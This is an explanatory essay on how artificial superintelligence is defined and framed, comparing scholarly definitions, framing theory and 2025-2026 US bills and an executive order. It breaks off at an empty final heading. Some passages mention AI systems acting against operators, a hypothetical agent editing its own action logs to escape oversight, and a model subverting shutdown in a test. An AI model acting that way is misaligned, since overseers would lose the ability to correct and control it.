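# How public debate defines and frames artificial superintelligence

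## What superintelligence and framing mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), in the usual scholarly sense, is a hypothetical artificial system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Politicians, executives and journalists also use the word for other things, and two American documents from September 2026 illustrate how widely the uses differ. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their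 official communications.

Trump gave the name "Super Intelligence" to exactly the technologies that federal law already counted as artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The term now refers both to a machine that Sanders and Casar want nobody to build and to software that is already running. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the White House used it that same week for America.gov, a portal where citizens ask about government services in plain language. Sanders and Casar's bill has its own definition and would not outlaw the portal, but someone who read Trump's meaning into the bill's title would conclude that it did. Most misunderstandings of this kind are harder to spot because the meanings are more similar.

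### From AI to superintelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the broad term for computer systems that do things people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. A chess engine is AI, and so is the large language model behind a chatbot. Someone who hears that a system is AI therefore learns very little about how capable it is or how many different things it can do.

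Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that roughly matches human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks. A chess engine that beats every living grandmaster is still far from AGI because it cannot do other cognitive tasks, such as drafting a tenancy agreement.

Superintelligence means exceeding human ability by a wide margin as well as across many domains. The scholarly sense goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the word in 2014 in nearly the terms given above. His definition doesn't specify how much better "greatly" means or how many domains make up "virtually all". It also matters whether the system has to outperform the average person, the best specialist in each field or humanity working together. A machine that is better than the average adult at almost everything may still be worse at tax law than a good tax lawyer. Even if it outperforms every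 specialist individually, it may not match what ten thousand of them can do together when they design and manufacture a new chip. People who talk about "smarter than human" AI often don't specify which comparison they mean.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which engineers use an AI system to write code and run experiments for its successor, which is better at that work and helps build the next system. The process speeds up if the systems improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. For example, if the first generation takes 12 months to build and each one halves the time needed for the next, the waits are 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and they always add up to less than 24 months. Much writing on the subject calls this runaway pattern an "intelligence explosion". Real development could not keep halving forever, since experiments and chip factories take time. If the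 problems instead get harder exactly as fast as the systems improve, every generation takes 12 months, even though each system still helps build the next. Many writers expect superintelligence to come about through recursive self-improvement, but the word refers to a level of ability, however it is reached. Human engineers might get there without recursive self-improvement, or the process might level off well short of superintelligence.

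### Selecting and stressing

The word "framing" has a loose everyday sense and a tighter one in the study of communication. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave an often-cited version of the tighter one. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, held that to frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The selection serves up to four functions:

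- defining a problem,
- naming its cause,
- passing moral judgement on it,
- proposing a remedy.

His example is American coverage of foreign news during the Cold War. Journalists picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side.

Entman noted that a single sentence can do several of these jobs, while many sentences in a text do none. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders came close to doing all four in one phrase, describing the bill as legislation "to stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The problem is uncontrollable machines, the cause is a few very rich men, the moral judgment is in the word "oligarchs", and the remedy is to stop them.

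Trump's order serves the same functions, but to a very different effect. He defines the problem as an outdated name. The cause he gives is that scientists chose it seventy years ago, before anyone had pictured systems like today's. He praises American innovators and the "limitless opportunities" ahead, and his remedy is a new name. His statement of purpose does not mention accidents, misuse or lost jobs. He is unlikely to have forgotten them, since he hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch that day to discuss AI risks, as Hindustan Times reported. Entman thought that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes.

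He also passed on the sociologist William Gamson's observation about frames packed into a single term, such as "affirmative action". Once most people have accepted the term, anyone who uses another word risks losing credibility or not being understood. Trump is deliberately attempting something like this. He told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", MeriTalk reported. But the replacement was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. Part of the audience knows that meaning, and Sanders was using the term in that sense as a warning in the same month.

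### Same facts in new words, or different facts

Researchers distinguish equivalence framing, in which a speaker puts logically equivalent information in different words, from emphasis framing, in which a speaker stresses some considerations about an issue over others. Entman's article contains a good example of each, though he used neither label.

The equivalence example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who told people that a disease would kill 600 Americans and asked them to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent. In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third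 chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The share choosing the certain option fell to 22 per cent, although only the wording had changed.

Entman's example of emphasis framing came from survey research by Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock on attitudes to AIDS. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The questions raised two separate considerations rather than restating one fact, and a thoughtful person could give weight to both. Entman added that somebody with strong convictions about civil liberties might reject testing even when the pollster mentions only health.

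The difference affects how to interpret a shift in opinion. A respondent who changes their choice when "200 saved" becomes "400 dead" has learned nothing new, so the change is hard to defend as reasoning. But someone who warms to AI on hearing about new medicines, or cools on hearing about machines that nobody can switch off, may be reacting to a good reason. Almost all framing in the debate over superintelligence is of this second kind. (An equivalence frame would describe the same risk as either "a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe" or "a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one".) Entman used the disease experiment to illustrate the power of framing in general, but a 50-point swing between two descriptions of one gamble is little evidence of how far a speech on cures or loss of control will change anyone's opinion.

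Trump's renaming falls between the two kinds of framing. The old and new names cover the same technologies in law, so the change looks like pure equivalence. But the White House argued in its fact sheet that the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of the systems, so by its own account people do not learn the same thing from the two names.

### Definition, frame and forecast

A speaker can sway an audience on superintelligence by changing the definition (what the word refers to), the frame (which aspects get attention) or the forecast (what the speaker expects to happen, when and with what probability). Each calls for a different kind of criticism. Events can prove a forecast wrong but not a definition, though a definition may be vague, useless for the purpose or far from what other people mean. A frame can leave out what matters most even if every statement in it is true.

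Confusion starts when people argue about one of these and believe they are arguing about another. Take this pair:

> "Superintelligence is already here."
>
> "Superintelligence is decades away."

These two forecasts may contradict each other only in appearance. If the first speaker uses "superintelligence" as Trump's order does, for AI in general, and the second uses it in the scholarly sense, then the first sentence is trivially true and the second is a contestable prediction about something else. The speakers might agree about every existing and future system, including the year each will arrive. To find out, each can drop the word and describe the system in question. If they then agree, their dispute was about the definition. Otherwise, they disagree about what machines will be able to do and can start looking for evidence.

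People can also seem to agree while meaning different things by superintelligence, which is harder to notice because nobody is arguing. Two people can both support a ban, one picturing a machine that outthinks all of humanity and the other a somewhat better version of the chatbot on her phone, and not discover that they disagree until somebody has to write the law.

Disputes about definitions still matter. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who try to get around the prohibition. Under such a law, criminal liability would depend heavily on whether a given system counts as superintelligence.

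### Optimists, catastrophists, pragmatists

Optimists think superintelligence is attainable and would be mainly beneficial, so they think people should build it. Catastrophists agree that it is attainable but think that building it with present methods would probably end in disaster. One example is loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. Catastrophists want governments to stop the work or delay it for a long time. Pragmatists, whatever they expect of the technology, think policy should be organised around actual systems, uses and institutions rather than a hypothetical superintelligence.

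This division simplifies the debate, partly because the positions do not all answer the same question. Optimists and catastrophists disagree about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, while pragmatists focus on what policy should address. A person can expect disaster from superintelligence and still think next year's legislation should deal with the models companies are selling now.

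Views also differ within each camp. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have called for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely, and strong public support; the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quoted their appeal in a March draft bill on data centres. Such a prohibition could eventually be lifted, unlike a permanent ban. Politicians mix the camps' positions. Sanders and Casar combine their ban with a new federal agency that would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, an institution a pragmatist might design. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, recounts that on the day Trump signed his very optimistic order, he also signed voluntary commitments on model controls and audits with the leaders of six technology companies.

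Opponents can also share more of a frame than they notice. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, in which political leaders argued hard over whether to fight soon or try sanctions first. Hardly any of them raised negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news and the public heard little about it. A pragmatist can make the same complaint about optimists and catastrophists, who make superintelligence the subject of debate by arguing over whether to build it.

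### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use texts to establish which definitions and frames people use and how often. They cannot determine the effect on an audience from texts alone, because salience depends partly on what readers already believe, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee its influence. Surveys record how people answer a particular question, but most respondents rely on considerations supplied by the question itself. In an experiment, researchers give different wordings to randomly chosen groups, so any difference beyond chance must come from the wording. However, participants often see one message without a rebuttal and respond within minutes. Policy records show what governments proposed and enacted, and when. It is much harder to establish whether a definition or frame influenced those decisions, rather than an accident, an election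 or a lobbyist.

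## How scholars and companies have defined the word

The British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" decades before "superintelligence" became the usual word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he required it to "far surpass" even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can and set off an "intelligence explosion".

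Self-improvement is therefore something Good inferred from his definition, not part of it. He also left danger out of the definition, which covers both docile and unruly machines. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The inference has a gap because Good compared the machine with one person at a time, and people design chips in teams. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that producing a new chip takes about 400 engineers. Running 400 copies of the machine might match such a team, but the definition does not guarantee that the copies would be affordable or work well together.

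### Thinking faster and thinking better

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He also wrote more loosely of "greater than human intelligence", without specifying how much greater, or at what. He thought it might come from a computer that "wakes up", a network together with its users, people closely linked to machines, or biology.

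Vinge added a distinction that most later definitions lack. "Weak superhumanity" is a humanlike mind that runs very fast. At a million times human speed, it would do about 114 years of thinking in an hour. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like. He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight.

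In 1998 Bostrom described a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Speed became an issue again in a mailing-list exchange about his definition, *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*. One participant argued that people could in principle do everything a computable superintelligence does by simulating it step by step, given enough time and resources. The argument is correct, but it mainly shows that a comparison needs a time limit. A machine that designs a vaccine in a week is better at designing vaccines than people who would need ten million years to work through its program by hand.

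### Which humans

In 1998, Bostrom compared superintelligence with individual humans. He did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, though they can do things that no single person can. He wrote that they are not intellects and are worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". He did not require a superintelligence to be a machine. In *FAQ* (1998), a message from that August, he allowed for a human brain with extra circuitry, and he left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

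Bostrom's best-known wording comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes its central requirement, that a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This wording replaces "the best human brains" with "humans". Bostrom offered it "tentatively". In a lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted another of Bostrom's definitions, which restores "the best current human minds" but asks only for "many very general cognitive domains". According to Wilks, Bostrom conceded that this one was vague. People quote these versions as if they were interchangeable, although a system could easily satisfy one and fail another.

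Few writers have tried to say how much "greatly" is. The philosopher David Chalmers did, in a definition that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints. He suggested a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He clearly meant an enormous difference, but nobody could use the definition as a test because there is no agreed unit for the distance between a mouse and a person.

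### Percentiles, margins and ten thousand experts

In 2023 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scheme called "Levels of AGI", which rates systems by percentiles of human performance instead of describing them only with adjectives. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, a "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" system at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The version of the scheme in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reserves the name "Artificial Superintelligence" for general systems at the superhuman level. It lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, separately as "superhuman narrow AI".

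Percentiles make clear which people a system is compared with, but not how far it outperforms them. A general system that is slightly better than the best human at each task reaches the top level, whereas Bostrom's definition requires it to be much better.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) gives a formula for the margin by which a system outperforms teams of experts. It groups tasks into families and divides the system's average lead in each family by the standard error of that lead. A family might count as won when the result is at least 2. But the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so a smaller lead is enough. If the lead has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, the standard error is 1 point with 100 tasks and 0.1 with 10,000, so the required lead falls from 2 points to 0.2. The formula therefore measures how sure an evaluator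 can be that the system is better at all, not whether it is greatly better.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since proposed a more demanding comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires a system to outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its rough example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The system should reliably do better than such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

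They give these hypothetical experts only the technology of 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard for superintelligence would rise as better tools made people more capable. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the work. Fixing the date and the time limit rules that out.

Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent if it performs about equally well with or without help from a large group of humans. They decided against this "human obsolescence" definition. It could set a much higher bar, since people might keep adding something to a very capable AI's work for a long time. It could also lead readers to forget that humans would still have to use the system to get anything they find worthwhile.

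*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI, the lower threshold, as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with ten equally weighted broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

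"A Definition of AGI" keeps Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and uses separate terms for an AI that can carry out AI research by itself ("Recursive AI") and one that makes human labour obsolete ("Replacement AI"). The distinction is useful because people often assume that the three would arrive together. The paper's AGI score stops at 100 per cent, where a system matches an educated adult, so it cannot distinguish that system from one that outthinks all of humanity.

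### What companies have put in writing

Companies have defined AGI more precisely than superintelligence. OpenAI's mission statement describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* cites December 2024 reporting that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a very different test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

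*Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, increasingly prefers to describe the goal as superintelligence. He gave his clearest account of what that involves in a 2023 post on governing superintelligence, written with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They anticipated systems that would exceed experts' skill in most domains, which is far short of "virtually all domains", and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

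Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only purpose is to build safe superintelligence. The founders promised that the product would be safe but did not specify what level of ability would make it a superintelligence. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal in September 2025. He described it as AI that can improve itself and surpass humans in all areas.

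### The definitions side by side

Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Alibaba has given enough detail to fill a row of the table. Two of the rows are definitions of AGI, which show how close that term can come in meaning to superintelligence.

| Definition | Breadth of tasks | Comparison class | Margin | Autonomy | Self-improvement | Harm condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any one person, however clever | "Far" | Not stated | Inferred, not required | None |
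| Vinge, 1993 | Not stated | Humans | Faster (weak) or a better kind of mind (strong) | Not stated | Expected, not required | None |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains | "Much" smarter | Not stated | Not required | None |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | "Humans" | "Greatly" | Not stated | Not required | None |
| Levels of AGI, top level | General | Every individual human | Any lead | Not stated | Not required | None |
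| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, 2025 | All the task families tested | Teams of experts | Statistically significant | A scale for autonomous systems | Required | None |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Virtually all tasks | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Reliably better, about ten times faster | Not stated | One possible route | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 (AGI) | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | None, a match is enough | Not stated | Has its own term | None |
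| OpenAI (AGI) | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | Any lead | "Highly autonomous" | Not required | None |

The last column is empty for every definition. Good and Vinge both worried about control, and Vinge thought human extinction was possible, but neither made danger part of the definition. Under all of these definitions, the claim that superintelligence is dangerous needs an argument. The phrase that Sanders' office used for his bill, "machines humans cannot control", differs because it excludes any machine that people could control.

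### A system that wins 98 tasks out of 100

Suppose researchers test a system on 100 professional tasks, and it beats the median professional on 98, the best specialist on 70 and a coordinated team of experts on 20. Whether it counts as a superintelligence depends on which definition is used.

- **Good:** no. There are 30 tasks on which it does not beat the cleverest person.
- **Bostrom in 1998:** no, because 70 fields out of 100 are not "practically every field".
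- **Bostrom in 2014:** it depends on who the "humans" are. With median professionals the system has probably covered "virtually all" domains, and the argument moves on to "greatly". With the best specialists it fails.
- **Levels of AGI:** it is at least "competent". If beating everybody on most tasks is enough for the top level, 70 will do and the system is a superintelligence. If the top level requires nearly all tasks, it isn't.
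- **Genewein and colleagues:** no, by a wide margin, since it beats the team on only 20.
- **OpenAI's wording for AGI:** probably yes, if the system works autonomously and the tasks are of similar economic value. Both 98 and 70 are "most".
- **Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI:** nobody can tell. Professional tasks do not reveal whether the system can store new long-term memories.

The figure of 98 depends on how the researchers drew up their list of tasks. If the two tasks the system fails were running a clinical trial and managing a building site, another team might split each into ten smaller tasks, and the system might fail all twenty. It would then have won 98 out of 118, or 83 per cent, without any change in its abilities. Counting also treats every task as equally important, although a system that cannot manage a long project may be unable to do much with its other 98 skills.

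"Greatly" is no easier to define. If one of the tasks is to find 100 errors hidden in a stack of contracts, the median lawyer might find 90 and the system 99. The system finds 10 per cent more errors, which sounds modest, but it is also only a tenth as likely to miss one. Both descriptions are accurate, so an enthusiast and a sceptic can choose different ones and disagree about whether the system is greatly better.

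### How the meaning drifts

The meaning drifts most easily when somebody lowers the threshold. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) uses "Superhuman AGI" for AI that can "fully replace human in real-world tasks and applications". A replacement only has to be good enough for the job, so a system could be "superhuman" in this sense without being better than the people it replaces. Even Genewein and colleagues, whose main definition is demanding, remark that a system at the level of human experts across a broad set of tasks "would arguably also constitute a form of artificial superintelligence". The invented system, which fell 80 tasks short of their main definition, might well qualify by this lower standard.

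A definition can relax one requirement while making another stricter. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) calls an AGI "superhuman" if it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game, is never outperformed in any other, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average. A system that did better than the human in 98 of 100 games but worse in two would not qualify, though one that did better in a single game and equally well in the other 99 could.

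A second change restricts the word to one field. In June 2025 Microsoft presented a system for diagnosing difficult medical cases under the title "The Path to Medical Superintelligence". Erler and Müller report that Bostrom had already allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences in his 2014 book. They give the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. By this definition, superintelligence is almost thirty years old and need not pose any risk of takeover. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude such systems. The adjective "medical" prevents confusion, but a headline that drops it makes a diagnostic program sound like the machine Good was writing about.

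Companies also use the word as a product name. In 2025, Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence". Microsoft has its own "Humanist Superintelligence". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) comments that this makes the debate about AGI and superintelligence "less metaphysical in nature and more about the project management and roadmap" of a product. If "superintelligence" is the name of a product line, then anything the company releases under that name is superintelligence, regardless of what it can do.

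The last kind of drift adds a property to the definition. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligence to exhibit "sustained positive curvature of self-improvement", meaning roughly that its improvement keeps speeding up. Wu's description for Alibaba also includes self-improvement. Good had presented self-improvement as a likely consequence of superintelligence. If it is part of the definition, then, oddly, a machine that beats every team of experts at everything is not a superintelligence if its engineers have blocked it from working on its successors.

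The meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has also shifted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls AGI "a family of related concepts" rather than a single threshold. One of these concepts requires only that a system can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Another requires it to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is nearly what Bostrom meant by superintelligence in 1998. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes the two terms by whom the system is compared with. Full AGI works at or beyond expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks, while superintelligence can do what no human "or even collection of humans" can. Because the definitions overlap, one forecaster may call a system AGI when another would call it superintelligence. Many writers use the terms interchangeably,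 a habit that *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes.

### Does the word need a sharp edge?

Genewein and colleagues make a good case that, at least for their purposes, nobody needs to fix the exact point at which superintelligence begins. They treat intelligence as a continuum and use a theoretical measure called the Legg-Hutter score, which is a system's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. As long as AGI and ASI are far apart on this scale, researchers can ask which routes lead from one to the other and what might block them. Similarly, doctors look for a cure for cancer without first agreeing how many years of remission count as a cure.

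A precise definition may still measure the wrong thing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using human performance as the reference point, because human abilities are themselves specialised. It proposes measuring how fast and how efficiently a system learns important new tasks, including ones that no human can do. Researchers would find it harder to adopt this proposal if they had already settled on a definition based on a list of 100 human professions.

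The case against a loosely defined term is strongest when someone has to decide whether a system qualifies. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* gives the best example, the reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies needed a test they could enforce, and they reportedly chose a financial one. Under it, a system that earned $100 billion from targeted advertising would be AGI, while a system that could do everything but was given away free would not. Google researchers argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that AGI's lack of empirical grounding also makes it hard for policymakers to design effective rules, and superintelligence has even less grounding.

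A more suspicious version of the argument is that the vagueness benefits somebody. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that three of the most cited recent definitions of AGI measure three different quantities, so a system can qualify as AGI under one and not another. It argues that the term spread as a marketing and fundraising label before it had any testable content, and notes that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned the term's usefulness while the company raises capital by promising to build AGI. This shows a motive for keeping the term vague, but not that anyone made it vague on purpose. Bostrom, who had nothing to sell, used equally vague wording in 1998.

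How precisely the word must be defined depends on how people use it. DeepMind's researchers can continue their work without classifying the system with 98 wins, but a prosecutor applying the Sanders and Casar bill would have to classify it.

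## Definitions in bills and government orders

Since September 2025, American politicians have written three different legal definitions of "superintelligence". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would apply the word only to a system that has three properties at once. Sanders and Casar would ban any system that has either of two properties. Trump's executive order, the only one of these texts in force, applies the word to all artificial intelligence, including spam filters.

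### Hawley and Blumenthal's three conditions

Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), on 29 September 2025. To be an artificial superintelligence under their bill, an AI must meet all of these conditions:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
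- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially change or improve itself so that it "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", with grave risks to humanity.

Hawley and Blumenthal's definition sets a low bar for ability. A system only has to match people in most domains, which is close to what scholars call AGI, whereas Bostrom's 2014 definition requires it to greatly exceed them in virtually all domains. Hawley and Blumenthal compensate with conditions on autonomy and self-modification. A machine far better than every human expert at everything would still fall outside their definition if it only answered one question at a time and nobody could easily make it do more.

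The AI meets each condition if it can "enable a device or software" to do what the condition describes, even if it can't do so unaided. Engineers usually build an agent by wrapping a language model in software that gives it tools, a memory and a task list. A model that only produces text on its own would therefore count if the wrapped version met the conditions.

### "Potentially", "plausibly" and "easily"

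The third condition in Hawley and Blumenthal's definition covers much more than a system that rewrites itself and escapes. The word "potentially" means that nobody needs to have seen the system modify itself. With "could plausibly", the modification doesn't have to defeat human oversight, as long as a reasonable person can see how it might. The definition also covers AI that "can easily be modified" to meet the conditions, so a system can qualify even if it doesn't meet them when it leaves the company.

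Suppose a company sells an agent that programs as well as a professional, but has locked it out of its own code. An engineer could give it access in an afternoon. The agent could then potentially rewrite the code that records its actions, and by editing those records it could plausibly escape oversight. On this loose reading, the agent meets the third condition even though it has never changed its own code and perhaps never would. Almost any system that is good enough at programming would also meet it, so the test would depend on little besides ability and autonomy.

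The words about easy modification stop a company from avoiding the definition by switching one feature off and letting its customers switch it back on. American firearms law similarly counts a weapon as a machine gun if someone can readily restore it to automatic fire. An examiner can test that by trying to restore the weapon with a set of tools and timing the work. Nobody has settled what "easily" means for a language model, which people can alter by changing a setting, by a week of extra training or by a project costing millions of dollars. The bill gives no figure for "easily" or "potentially". If an evaluator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent could rewrite its records, a lawyer could argue either way about whether that counts as "potentially".

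A court might read the closing words about "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity" as a further requirement, which would narrow the definition again because somebody would have to show that the particular system poses such risks. Or it might read them as the senators' comment on this kind of self-modification in general, which would require no further proof.

### Sanders and Casar's definition changed in three weeks

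Sanders and Casar published their first definition on 3 September 2026, in the summary of a bill they had not yet introduced. They defined artificial superintelligence as AI that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covered AI capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

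Several of these phrases also appear in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, so Sanders and Casar probably borrowed them. But they dropped the requirements of autonomy and self-modification, loosened "most" to "a broad range", and made ability alone sufficient. The result was almost exactly the usual definition of AGI. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on the same day, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it was AGI in the usual sense, it would also have counted as a banned superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's definition.

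In the press release that went with the summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders set a higher threshold, promising a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence". The release also listed systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those to ban, whereas in the summary a new federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities. It is therefore unclear which approach would apply to a model that disabled an off switch during a test.

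Sanders and Casar had moved towards the stricter wording by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. Their release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The definition no longer covers systems that only match humans, and it replaces "a broad range" with "most". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill text in much the same terms. Neither account mentions easy modification, though the bill itself may still include it. The stricter wording also omits "greatly", so a system that narrowly exceeds humans across most domains would qualify.

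The sponsors kept the alternative test, a harm condition of a kind that none of the scholars and companies in the previous section used. In the September 3 summary, disempowering humanity included "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. "Undermining" is a very broad word, and the later release mentions only overthrowing. The release also shortens the test to having sufficient capabilities "to destroy or disempower humanity", while Stan reports that the bill covers a system able to plan and carry this out. The difference would matter for a program that only designs lethal viruses. Such a program might give a person the means to destroy humanity, but it could not plan the destruction or carry it out.

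Casar has also described superintelligence only by its danger. In a television clip (Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*), he called it AI so powerful that "it goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". A viewer could support banning such AI without supporting a ban on a system that beats most people at most tasks but shuts down whenever asked.

Each added condition narrows Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, because a system must meet "all" of them, but widens Sanders and Casar's, which joins its conditions with "or". For example, if 50 AI systems outperformed humans in most domains and 5 could disempower humanity, a definition that required both properties would cover at most 5 systems, while Sanders and Casar's would cover at least 50.

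### An office agent and a spam filter

Two hypothetical systems show how much these definitions differ. One is an agent that matches professionals at most desk work, from bookkeeping to drafting contracts. It can pursue a broad goal for weeks, but it cannot alter itself. Its developers used 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The other is an ordinary spam filter, which has learned from examples to recognise junk mail and moves it to a separate folder.

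| Text | Is the office agent a superintelligence? | Is the spam filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Only if someone could easily enable it to modify itself | No |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | Yes | No |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September 2026 | Yes if "human" means an average adult, no if it means a professional | No |
| Executive Order 14434, 29 September 2026 | Yes | Yes |

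Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, whether the agent counts as superintelligence depends on why it cannot alter itself. If it is very poor at machine-learning engineering, it does not meet the third condition. If it has the skill and lacks only access to its own code, it probably qualifies, because someone could easily give it that access.

The agent clearly meets Sanders and Casar's definition of 3 September, since it matches people across a broad range of tasks. Their later wording doesn't specify which humans to compare it with, and under the bill a prison sentence could depend on that choice. The agent exceeds human performance in most domains of desk work if the comparison is with average adults, but in none if it is with the professionals.

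A spam filter may well recognise junk mail faster and more accurately than any person, but neither bill covers it because it does only that one task. Trump's order does cover it. The order defines "Super Intelligence" using a federal statute's definition of artificial intelligence (15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)), which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter fits this definition because it decides which messages are junk, an objective set by its makers.

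### What the developers would face

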